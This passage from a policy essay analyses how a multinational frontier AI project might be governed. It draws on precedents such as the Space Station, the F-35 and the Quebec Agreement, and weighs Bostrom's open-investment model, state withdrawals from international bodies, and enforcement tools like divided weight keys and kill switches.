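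Washington had a serious security reason, and several allies shared it, but a partner in an AI project would notice that Washington made the judgment. If that partner later bought Chinese chips, or let a Chinese company run a data centre near the project's own, the lead state would decide whether that was a threat. A treaty could require, say, six of the other eight members to agree before anyone lost access to the models. Partners would then have a formal vote on that subject, and the lead state would still decide everything else.

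### Consensus first on the Space Station

The United States, Russia, Japan, Canada and a group of European countries share the International Space Station. NASA and the Government of Japan's *MoU on Space Station Cooperation* (1998) and parallel agreements with the other agencies divide responsibilities among the partners and set up a structure for managing the station. The board that coordinates the station's operation tries to reach consensus. If it can't do so in the time available, its chair, a NASA official, may decide.

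At Intelsat, the United States needed fewer extra votes on some subjects after a delay, but it still needed a few. On the Space Station, by contrast, a deadlock leaves the decision to the United States as chair. However, the chair can't change the rights that the agreements guarantee, some of them valuable. Japan keeps 51% of the use of the laboratory it built. Each partner also judges whether a proposed use of its own section is for peaceful purposes, so the United States can't overrule Japan about military experiments in the Japanese laboratory.

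Two disputes in 2001 show the limits of the rule for both the lead state and its partners. To control its costs, the United States dropped a living module and a rescue craft, which limited the crew to three instead of the planned seven. Its partners protested because their laboratories needed astronauts to run them, but they couldn't make Congress pay. The crew didn't grow to six until 2009. Russia, meanwhile, decided to fly a paying tourist, Dennis Tito, to the station. The American, European, Canadian and Japanese agencies objected, but Russia had the rocket and its own docking port, and it flew him anyway.

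Russia had influence over the International Space Station because it owned parts that the station couldn't do without, including the engines that help keep it in orbit. After the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the other partners couldn't remove Russia as easily as the F-35 program's members had removed Turkey. An AI project could give its partners similar influence by spreading the computing power across their territory. Belfield considers this but prefers a cluster in the United States, because a scattered one would be less efficient and harder to secure. He cites an experiment in which a small model took 1.7 to 2.3 times as long to train when the work was divided between sites. A lead state in a race would be reluctant to accept that delay, although the members could train in one place and still run finished models in several.

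### A fighter without an agreed leader

France and Germany announced in 2017 that they would jointly develop a fighter and accompanying drones, in a programme called the Future Combat Air System (FCAS). Spain joined in 2019. The French company Dassault was to lead work on the fighter, while Airbus represented Germany and Spain. The three countries expected to share the costs and work roughly equally.

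Dassault and Airbus soon disagreed about what leading meant. In 2025 Dassault's chief executive, Éric Trappier, complained that Dassault could not lead with a third of the say while Airbus had two thirds. The governments hoped to settle the dispute by the end of that year but failed. In February 2026 the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, questioned whether Germany needed the same aircraft as France, which wants one that can carry nuclear weapons and land on an aircraft carrier.

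This partly supports the case for one decision-maker. A French government with the final say could have settled the division of work, but Germany might then have left sooner. The United Kingdom, Italy and Japan are developing a rival fighter through a company that their industries own in equal thirds and that was running by 2025. Equal partners can evidently work together when they want much the same aircraft.

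### Bostrom's investment model

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) proposes bringing in foreigners as investors instead of giving their governments seats on a board. People, funds and governments around the world could buy shares in one or more AI companies. Each company would be subject to the laws of its host state, which in his main example is the United States. He thinks this could start much sooner than a treaty-based project, because company law already exists and private investors could supply the money.

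In Bostrom's illustration, the company has three classes of shares, carrying one, ten and 1,000 votes per share. Anyone could buy the one-vote shares, while the other two classes might be reserved for citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI. The founders and other key parties could receive the 1,000-vote shares. Bostrom suggests that any one foreign country might own up to about 20% of the company.

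We can infer little about influence from that limit. Suppose a company has 60 shares with one vote each, 39 with ten votes each and one with 1,000 votes, for a total of 1,450.

| Class | Share of profits | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|
| One vote per share | 60% | 4% |
| Ten votes per share | 39% | 27% |
| 1,000 votes per share | 1% | 69% |

A country that owned 20 of the ordinary shares would receive a fifth of the profits but only 1.4% of the votes. The owner of the single founder's share would win every ordinary vote. Bostrom says his numbers are only illustrative, and he would like both profits and votes to be widely spread. An investor would still need to check the share classes first.

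Even a majority of the votes gives control only over the company. Shareholders can replace the directors, and through them influence which products the company builds, to whom it sells them and how much it spends on safety. But they can't release a model that the US government has forbidden. The government could also vet the company's staff, restrict exports and halt development until the company met a safety standard. If it restricted exports, a foreign shareholder might collect dividends from a model that nobody in its own country could use.

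So the host state can never lose a vote on a release, but the company can still decline to build something the government wants. Bostrom likes this "dual veto" because neither the government nor the company would have all the power. The company's veto is weaker, because the US government can use the Defense Production Act to make companies put its orders first. A government committee that reviews foreign investment can block a purchase, and its terms may cap foreign ownership or restrict foreign investors' votes and access to information. The host state could therefore take away some of the votes that attracted foreign investors.

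Bostrom wants the United States to promise not to nationalise the company, impose special taxes on it or force foreigners to sell their shares. Treaties could back these promises, and rich and well-connected American shareholders would also have reason to oppose seizure. Other governments could regulate the company's products at home, lobby Washington, sue if the company neglected a legally defined public mission, and as a last resort seize data centres on their own territory.

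He also describes a technical safeguard. Several countries would each hold a cryptographic key and regularly send a signed message to the data centres, which would run only while enough messages arrived. With nine countries and a minimum of four messages, any six could stop the machines by staying silent, but no single country could. The United States might agree to this if it trusted most of the nine. But it might be able to remove the mechanism from data centres on its own territory before breaking its promise.

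Bostrom argues that open investment would spread influence more fairly than an American national project, which would leave out 95.8% of the world's people. He compares their Gini coefficients, which measure inequality from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to nearly 1, when one person has everything. He estimates 0.90 to 0.92 for share ownership worldwide and 0.96 for a project that only Americans control, all equally. The difference is small, and the first figure measures shares owned, not votes. If there are several share classes, control could easily be more concentrated than ownership. Bostrom is more persuasive when he compares open investment with the present, because a foreign fund that can buy any voting shares has slightly more say than one that can't.

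Governments might still prefer an AI project modeled on Intelsat. Bostrom acknowledges that a partnership between states could seem more legitimate, and that the United States would normally tax an American company's profits before foreigners received their share.

### Paying for a project someone else controls

A lead state that only has to consult its partners can act quickly when they disagree, and it is more likely to join. But faster decisions don't guarantee that the project will be finished sooner. The F-35 program had one government in charge, and Belfield himself calls it notorious for delays and overspending. Consultation removes bargaining over votes, but it doesn't solve the problems of changing requirements or immature technology.

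Whether partners would pay is a harder problem. Eight governments put money into the F-35, a project they don't control, in return for aircraft, contracts and information. The United States wanted the United Kingdom to pay about 10% of the development cost, each second-level partner 5% and each third-level partner 1% to 2%. According to GAO, none met its target. Together they paid just under 14%. At that share, partners would contribute about $41 billion to a $300 billion AI project, leaving the United States to pay $259 billion.

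An AI project might attract more money from partners than a joint fighter jet program, because they could gain far more from advanced AI. But they would ask why they should pay in advance for something American companies might sell them later. The lead state's best response is to guarantee them access, such as a fixed share of the computing power or the right to run a model in their own country. A small partner could value this guarantee more than a vote, since it would usually be outvoted.

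The lead state's promise to its partners would also have to survive a change of government in Washington. After the Second World War, the United States shut Britain out of atomic work they had begun together, despite a wartime promise of cooperation. A partner that uses a model through a central service in the United States could lose access within minutes, whereas a country that has received its F-35s at least has the aircraft, even if it relies on American parts and software. Partners could ask to hold a copy of the model weights, pay in stages, or keep keys like those in Bostrom's scheme. These safeguards would all reduce the lead state's freedom. If six partners can switch off the data centres, they effectively have a vote, and Washington may object to that for the same reasons it would object to a formal one.

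Supporters of a single decision-maker can also point out that everyone would know whom to blame. The US government answers to American voters, Congress and the courts, and Belfield wants strong oversight from both Congress and the courts. Partners' citizens can't vote in American elections, but they might benefit indirectly from this oversight. For example, Congress's auditor interviewed officials from the F-35's partner countries and published their concerns, though it can only recommend changes.

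The same structure could make the US government more powerful at home and abroad. In the later stages of Belfield's plan, chipmakers would sell their best chips first, and perhaps only, to the project. He estimates that this could reduce the number of leading Western projects from about four to one. He responds to the concern about concentrated power by arguing that rising costs are already concentrating AI in a few companies, and that a purely national project would be easier to misuse. Both points are reasonable, but a government can more easily use one project it directs than four competing companies that can refuse it.

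Allied staff inside the project would make misuse harder to hide. Partner staff on the F-35 programme complained in the early years that they saw too little, but they later gained access to most of the unclassified documents. Some information remained open only to Americans, and in an AI project, information about the most dangerous uses would probably be open only to the lead state's staff.

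## Whether a lead state that loses a vote complies, withholds money or leaves

A lead state that has promised only to consult its partners can overrule them openly. If it has promised to follow a vote and loses, it can comply, stay in the project but withhold money or cooperation, or leave. Nobody can force it to comply, so it will do so only if it considers the alternatives worse.

Suppose the project is worth 60 units to the lead state, and going on alone is worth 40, minus 10 for lost suppliers and angry allies. Leaving would then be worth 30, so the state will obey any decision that lowers the project's value to it by less than 30. If American companies catch up with the project and going alone becomes worth 55 before the same deduction, the limit falls to 15 under the same voting rule. A partner that can't build a frontier model alone would accept much larger losses.

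### A model of when the lead state stays

Malis, Rosendorff and Smith (2021), in *A Political Economy of International Organizations*, asked how far a powerful state can influence an organisation before some members would do better outside it. Their model has a lead state, many partners and a staff, and resembles the World Bank. Each possible project has a public value, which matters only to the partners, and a political value, which matters only to the lead state. The staff want as many projects approved as possible but dislike losing votes. They choose projects in four steps:

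1. The lead state learns a project's political value and announces how it will vote. The staff and each partner estimate the public value, with some error.
2. The staff decide whether to recommend the project. If they do, they publish their estimate.
3. The lead state votes yes if the political value exceeds its share of the cost. A partner votes yes if the public value it expects exceeds its own share.
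4. If the project passes, every member pays, including those that voted no.

Let α be the lead state's share of the votes and q the share needed to pass a project. The fraction of the partners' votes that a project needs is then

**(q − α) / (1 − α) with the lead state's support, and q / (1 − α) without it.**

If the lead state has 40% of the votes and a simple majority decides, a project it supports needs only a sixth of the partners' votes, while one it opposes needs five sixths. The staff therefore recommend weaker projects when the lead state supports them, even if it puts no pressure on the staff. The partners tolerate this because the lead state pays much of the cost and the staff help them find good projects.

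If the lead state can almost pass projects alone, the staff's advice is of little use to the partners, and they won't join. When Harry Dexter White was designing the IMF, he similarly doubted that many countries would join a fund that one or two powers controlled.

The lead state also has a limit, which depends on how well the staff judge public value. If they judge it perfectly, the partners follow their advice and the lead state's vote hardly matters. Suppose the lead state gains 5 from each approved project it likes, loses 5 from each one it dislikes, and pays 0.5 towards each. On average, it gains 0.5 per project if it likes 60% of them, but loses 0.5 if it likes only half.

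Between these limits, the organisation survives because both sides do better inside it, though they may renegotiate. If the partners grow richer and the lead state cares less about political projects, the lead state can give up some votes in return for paying less. If the staff improve, the partners are content, but the lead state may want more votes or lower payments, and may threaten to leave if the partners refuse.

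In an AI project, the equivalent staff would test AI models and advise on whether to start a training run or release a model. The theoretical model implies that better tests would make the lead state's votes worth less, so that state might prefer moderately competent testers to highly competent ones. This probably exaggerates the conflict, because a real lead state would also want to know if an AI model was dangerous.

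Malis and colleagues infer leaving by comparing what each side gets inside and outside, rather than including it as a move in the game. They assume that members always pay for approved projects, which rules out withholding money. They also assume that the lead state can't pass a project alone, so their model doesn't cover a lead state with 52% of the votes under a simple majority, though it could cover that state if approval required two thirds.

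### Withdrawals since 1914

States rarely leave international organisations, and many that do leave later return. *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026) counts 387 withdrawals between 1914 and 2022, or three to four a year across 534 organisations. Another 101 exits were suspensions, in which the other members excluded a state. In an article for Good Authority, a political science site, the two researchers add that 127 countries withdrew from 90 organisations, and that about half of these countries later returned.

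About two thirds of withdrawals were attempts to negotiate change. States threaten to leave far more often than they do, and by some estimates they carry out only about 10% of their threats. In 2018 the United States threatened to leave the Universal Postal Union, won lower costs and stayed.

States are more likely to withdraw when their views have diverged from other members' views, or when their power is declining and they expect less influence later. A lead state that expects AI to make it stronger could wait and bargain later, although its alternatives to membership would also improve. Daßler and Heinkelmann-Wild found that states leave powerful organisations more often, but von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found no such pattern.

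An organisation usually outlives the departure of one member. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024), in *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?*, examined 532 organisations and found that withdrawals in general did not make collapse more likely. Withdrawals by founders did make it more likely, but organisations that lost an economically powerful member were more likely to survive, often because they reformed or the member returned. The lead state in an AI project would be both a founder and an economically powerful member, so the first finding suggests that its departure would make collapse more likely and the second suggests the opposite. Neither finding may apply to a project that depends on one member for half of its money and equipment, because few of the organisations studied did.

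These counts don't separate withdrawals that followed a lost vote from other withdrawals, so they can't show how often a defeated state leaves. They also leave out states that stay and obstruct. The United States has remained in the World Trade Organization but has blocked new judges for its appeals body. As a result, the body has been unable to hear appeals since December 2019. It now has no judges, so a government that loses a case can avoid a final ruling by appealing.

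### Britain's veto over the atomic bomb

Britain once had a formal veto over the use of American atomic bombs. Roosevelt and Churchill combined their countries' work on the bomb in the *Quebec Agreement* of August 1943. Neither country could use the weapon against a third party, or give a third party information about the weapon, without the other's consent. Three Americans, two Britons and a Canadian formed a committee to agree on the programme and allocate scarce materials. The agreement gave the committee no voting rule and left it under the governments' control.

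The United States respected the consent clause in 1945. The State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee* (1945) record that on 4 July, twelve days before the first test, Field Marshal Wilson told the committee that Britain agreed to the use of the weapon against Japan. Britain was also at war with Japan and had little reason to object, so nobody knows whether the United States would have accepted a refusal.

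Roosevelt and Churchill agreed in 1944 that full collaboration would continue after Japan's defeat unless both countries agreed to end it. When Roosevelt died, the responsible American officials had no authenticated copy of this agreement, and the Secretary of War had to ask the British for one.

Arneson's *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations* describes how the collaboration broke down soon after the war. In November 1945 the American, British and Canadian leaders promised "full and effective cooperation". Britain then asked for help building reactors to make plutonium. American officials worried that an enemy could reach reactors in Britain in a future war, and that a new agreement would have to be registered with the United Nations. President Truman told the British prime minister, Clement Attlee, that the promise covered only basic science. Attlee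 replied that Britain had given up its own atomic work during the war and was entitled to the information. In 1946 Congress passed a law restricting the sharing of atomic secrets. Most of its members knew nothing of the Quebec Agreement.

From July 1946 Britain and the United States divided new uranium ore equally, and British stocks grew far beyond what Britain needed while the American programme ran short. Meanwhile, two influential senators, Vandenberg and Hickenlooper, were urging the American government to get rid of the British veto, according to a State Department record of a later conversation. The United States reopened negotiations in late 1947.

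The new arrangement of January 1948 replaced the Quebec Agreement and ended the veto. The United States then received most of the available ore. Britain got less information than it wanted, in nine agreed areas and only as far as American law allowed. According to an American briefing text in the State Department files, the governments had removed "embarrassing political provisions" informally, by recording the change in the committee's minutes. American lawyers thought this didn't require the Senate's approval.

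Britain's veto lasted less than five years. Britain had earned it mainly with scientific work that the Americans already had by 1945, but they returned to negotiate because they still needed uranium. A partner that had already given an AI project its money and researchers might also find it hard to defend its vote. A treaty approved by legislatures would be harder to change through a committee's minutes, but the lead state could still withdraw from it.

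### The credentials vote of 1982

The United States provided a much clearer case of a state walking out after losing a vote when it suspended its participation in the IAEA in 1982. Israel had bombed an Iraqi reactor in June 1981, and at the General Conference in September 1982 Israel's opponents tried to suspend it from the agency, but they didn't get the required two-thirds majority. They then asked the Conference to reject the credentials of Israel's delegation, the papers that allow delegates to take part. This required only a simple majority and passed by 41 votes to 39, with 5 abstentions.

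The American delegation left the meeting. The United States, which paid about a quarter of the agency's budget, then suspended its participation and withheld money. It returned in early 1983, after the agency confirmed that Israel could participate fully as a member. The United States got most of what it wanted within about five months by withholding money and threatening to leave for good.

When the United States lost a vote over Israel in 2009, however, it stayed in the agency and kept paying. That resolution only called on Israel to act, whereas the 1982 vote excluded its delegates. The 1982 vote also shows how a majority can get round a high threshold by using a procedure with a lower one. If an AI project required two thirds of the votes to expel a member but only a simple majority to reject its delegates, the two-thirds requirement would offer little protection.

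### Seabed rules rewritten for an absent member

In April 1982, states adopted the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea by 130 votes to 4, with the United States voting against. The treaty covers most uses of the sea and created the International Seabed Authority to license mining outside national waters. The Reagan administration refused to sign, partly because it wanted more influence over the authority's decisions and feared that other members could change the mining rules without American consent.

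Other governments agreed in 1994 to change the terms, largely to attract the United States and other industrial countries. The authority's council has 36 members in four chambers. The new terms would guarantee the United States a place in a chamber of four large consumers of minerals. When the council votes on a substantive decision, passing it takes a two-thirds majority, and a majority of any one chamber can block it. The United States could therefore block a decision with two allies in its chamber. If the other three members each voted by coin toss, at least two would side with it half the time. As a large contributor, it would also have a seat on the finance committee, which decides by consensus, so it could block spending alone.

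The United States obtained much of the formal protection it had asked for but remained outside the authority. Forethought tentatively suggests this was because the authority wouldn't agree to weighted voting, but that can't be the whole explanation, since the Clinton administration accepted the new terms and signed the 1994 agreement. The treaty still needed the votes of two thirds of the Senate, and the full Senate has never voted on it.

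The United States now issues its own licenses for seabed mining. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits for mining in international waters under a 1980 American law, without the approval of the International Seabed Authority. In January 2026 the US ocean agency let companies apply for exploration and commercial mining in a single process. Members of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea maintain that only the authority can permit such mining.

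The other governments made their concessions before the Senate had committed to anything. Partners in an AI project could make their concessions take effect only once the lead state had ratified the treaty. If its legislature refused, they would still have those concessions to offer in the next negotiation.

### American withdrawals in 2025 and 2026

The United States has recently left, or announced that it will leave, many international bodies. Few of these decisions had much to do with losing a particular vote.

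| Body | What the United States did | Connection to a lost vote |
|---|---|---|
| UNESCO | Announced its withdrawal in July 2025, effective 31 December 2026 | Partial: it cited the admission of Palestine, which it had opposed in 2011 |
| UN Human Rights Council | Ended its participation in February 2025 | Indirect: it complained of bias, not of one particular vote |
| World Health Organization | Announced its withdrawal in January 2025 and left a year later | None cited |
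| 66 international bodies | Announced its withdrawal in January 2026 | None cited |
| Group of States against Corruption | Gave notice in September 2026 | None cited |

UNESCO, the UN body for education, science and culture, admitted Palestine in 2011 by 107 votes to 14, with 52 abstentions. American law then automatically stopped the country's payments, which had covered about 22% of the budget, although the Obama administration wanted to keep paying. The United States lost its right to vote in UNESCO in 2013 for not paying, left at the end of 2018 and returned in 2023. In 2025 it announced that it would leave again, citing the admission of Palestine among other complaints. The 2011 vote contributed to this latest withdrawal but can't explain it by itself, because the United States had rejoined while Palestine was a member.

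The connection is weaker at the Human Rights Council, which often passed resolutions on Israel that the United States opposed. UNN's *The United States explained its withdrawal from the UN Human Rights Council* (2026) lists anti-American rhetoric, antisemitism and leniency towards repressive governments as the stated reasons. The United States blamed the World Health Organization for its handling of the Covid pandemic and objected to the size of American payments.

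Only six of the 66 bodies are formal intergovernmental organisations by von Borzyskowski and Vabulas's definition. Leaving six would still be unusual, because the United States had previously made only 18 such withdrawals, and never more than two in one year. The *ExitUS Dataset*, which counts more broadly, lists more than 160 cases since 1945 in which the United States withdrew support from an agreement or organisation. Lee (2026), in *US withdraws from European anti-corruption panel*, reports that only Russia and Belarus had previously left the anti-corruption group, which monitors how states prevent bribery and other abuses. The administration's general complaint is that international bodies exceed their mandates, work inefficiently or don't adapt to American policy.

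Protection against losing votes therefore wouldn't guarantee that the United States stayed in an AI project. A new administration might leave because it disliked the project's purpose or cost. But von Borzyskowski and Vabulas observe that the United States has stayed in the UN, where it has a veto in the Security Council, and in the World Bank, where it has the largest share of votes. Formal power probably makes membership more attractive, though the United States might also have stayed for these organisations' other benefits. Congress can also fail to provide money even when the president supports a project, as it did for years with IMF reform.

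### Making a vote physically binding

Partners that don't trust a lead state to obey a vote could try to make disobedience difficult. Forethought proposes encrypting the model weights, giving each of the nine founders a part, and requiring six to agree before anyone can unlock them. This would stop one government from releasing a stored model or moving it to its own machines without permission.

The mathematics of dividing a secret in this way dates from 1979, and the organisation that manages the internet's domain names already needs at least three of seven keyholders to use its master key. But Forethought adds the condition "if technically feasible" because a model is harder to protect than a key. Divided keys protect a stored model much better than one in use, because a data centre has to decrypt the weights to run the model, and a government that controls the building might copy them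 at that point. Some chips can protect data while they use it, but researchers with physical access to the machines have broken several such protections.

The divided keys also don't match Forethought's voting rule, which lets the United States veto a release because it holds 52% of the votes. Any six founders could unlock the weights, so six of the United States' eight partners could do so without it. If each partner decided by coin toss, at least six would agree to unlock them in 37 of 256 cases, or 14%. The United States would probably demand that nobody could unlock the weights without its part. It would still need five partners to agree, and if they decided by coin toss, it would fail to get them 64% of the time, as under the six-of-nine voting rule.

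Shut-off switches would let partners stop a run or a deployed model after the lead state ignored a vote. Any data centre's owner can already cut its power, but a switch that works from abroad, and that the host government can't remove or bypass, is much further from ready. The regular signed messages in Bostrom's scheme could serve as such a switch if the chips themselves checked for them, but it is very uncertain whether a state with months of access to the hardware could defeat this check.

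Forethought doesn't specify whether each founder could use its kill switch alone. If so, every founder would effectively have a veto over whether the machines kept running. Suppose each founder has an independent 1% chance of using its switch in any month. The machines would then have a 34% chance of running for a year without interruption. If three founders had to act in the same month to stop them, that chance would rise to about 99.9%. Requiring several founders to act makes deadlock and accidental shutdowns less likely, but it also makes it harder for one founder with good reason for alarm to act quickly.

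Spreading data centres over several countries is the most practical of these measures, since AI companies already operate in many countries. It would prevent the lead state from seizing all the equipment at once. It need not cause gridlock in voting, but a training run that used every site would stop if one host withdrew. There would also be more sites to protect from theft. Belfield reported in 2024 that no AI company had reached the third of five security levels, which is meant to stop criminal gangs and insiders.

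A lead state that left could seize the half of Forethought's computing power located in the United States. If each generation of models needs ten times as much computing power as the last, losing the other half would set it back about 0.3 of a generation. With a new generation every one or two years, it would be only about four to seven months behind the full project. It could also requisition chips from American companies. If the partners' half were spread evenly, each would have about 6% of the total, and they might struggle to combine their sites after the split.

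Half of the computing power would be worth less to the United States without a usable copy of the weights, so the effect of dividing the data centres depends heavily on dividing the keys. The United States would also eventually need new chips, which suppliers such as the Netherlands and Japan could make harder to get. But if the project was close to a decisive advance, a lead of a few months might matter more to Washington than supplies in later years.

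Partners that could not stop a forbidden training run could also try to detect it. Belfield describes a proposal to send cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that failed to respond in time might be busy with an undeclared training run. Inspectors could check that nobody had tampered with the chips, and the reports would not need to reveal what the chips were computing. The lead state could still expel the inspectors, but that would warn its partners during the run, and they could stop their payments and chip deliveries before it finished.
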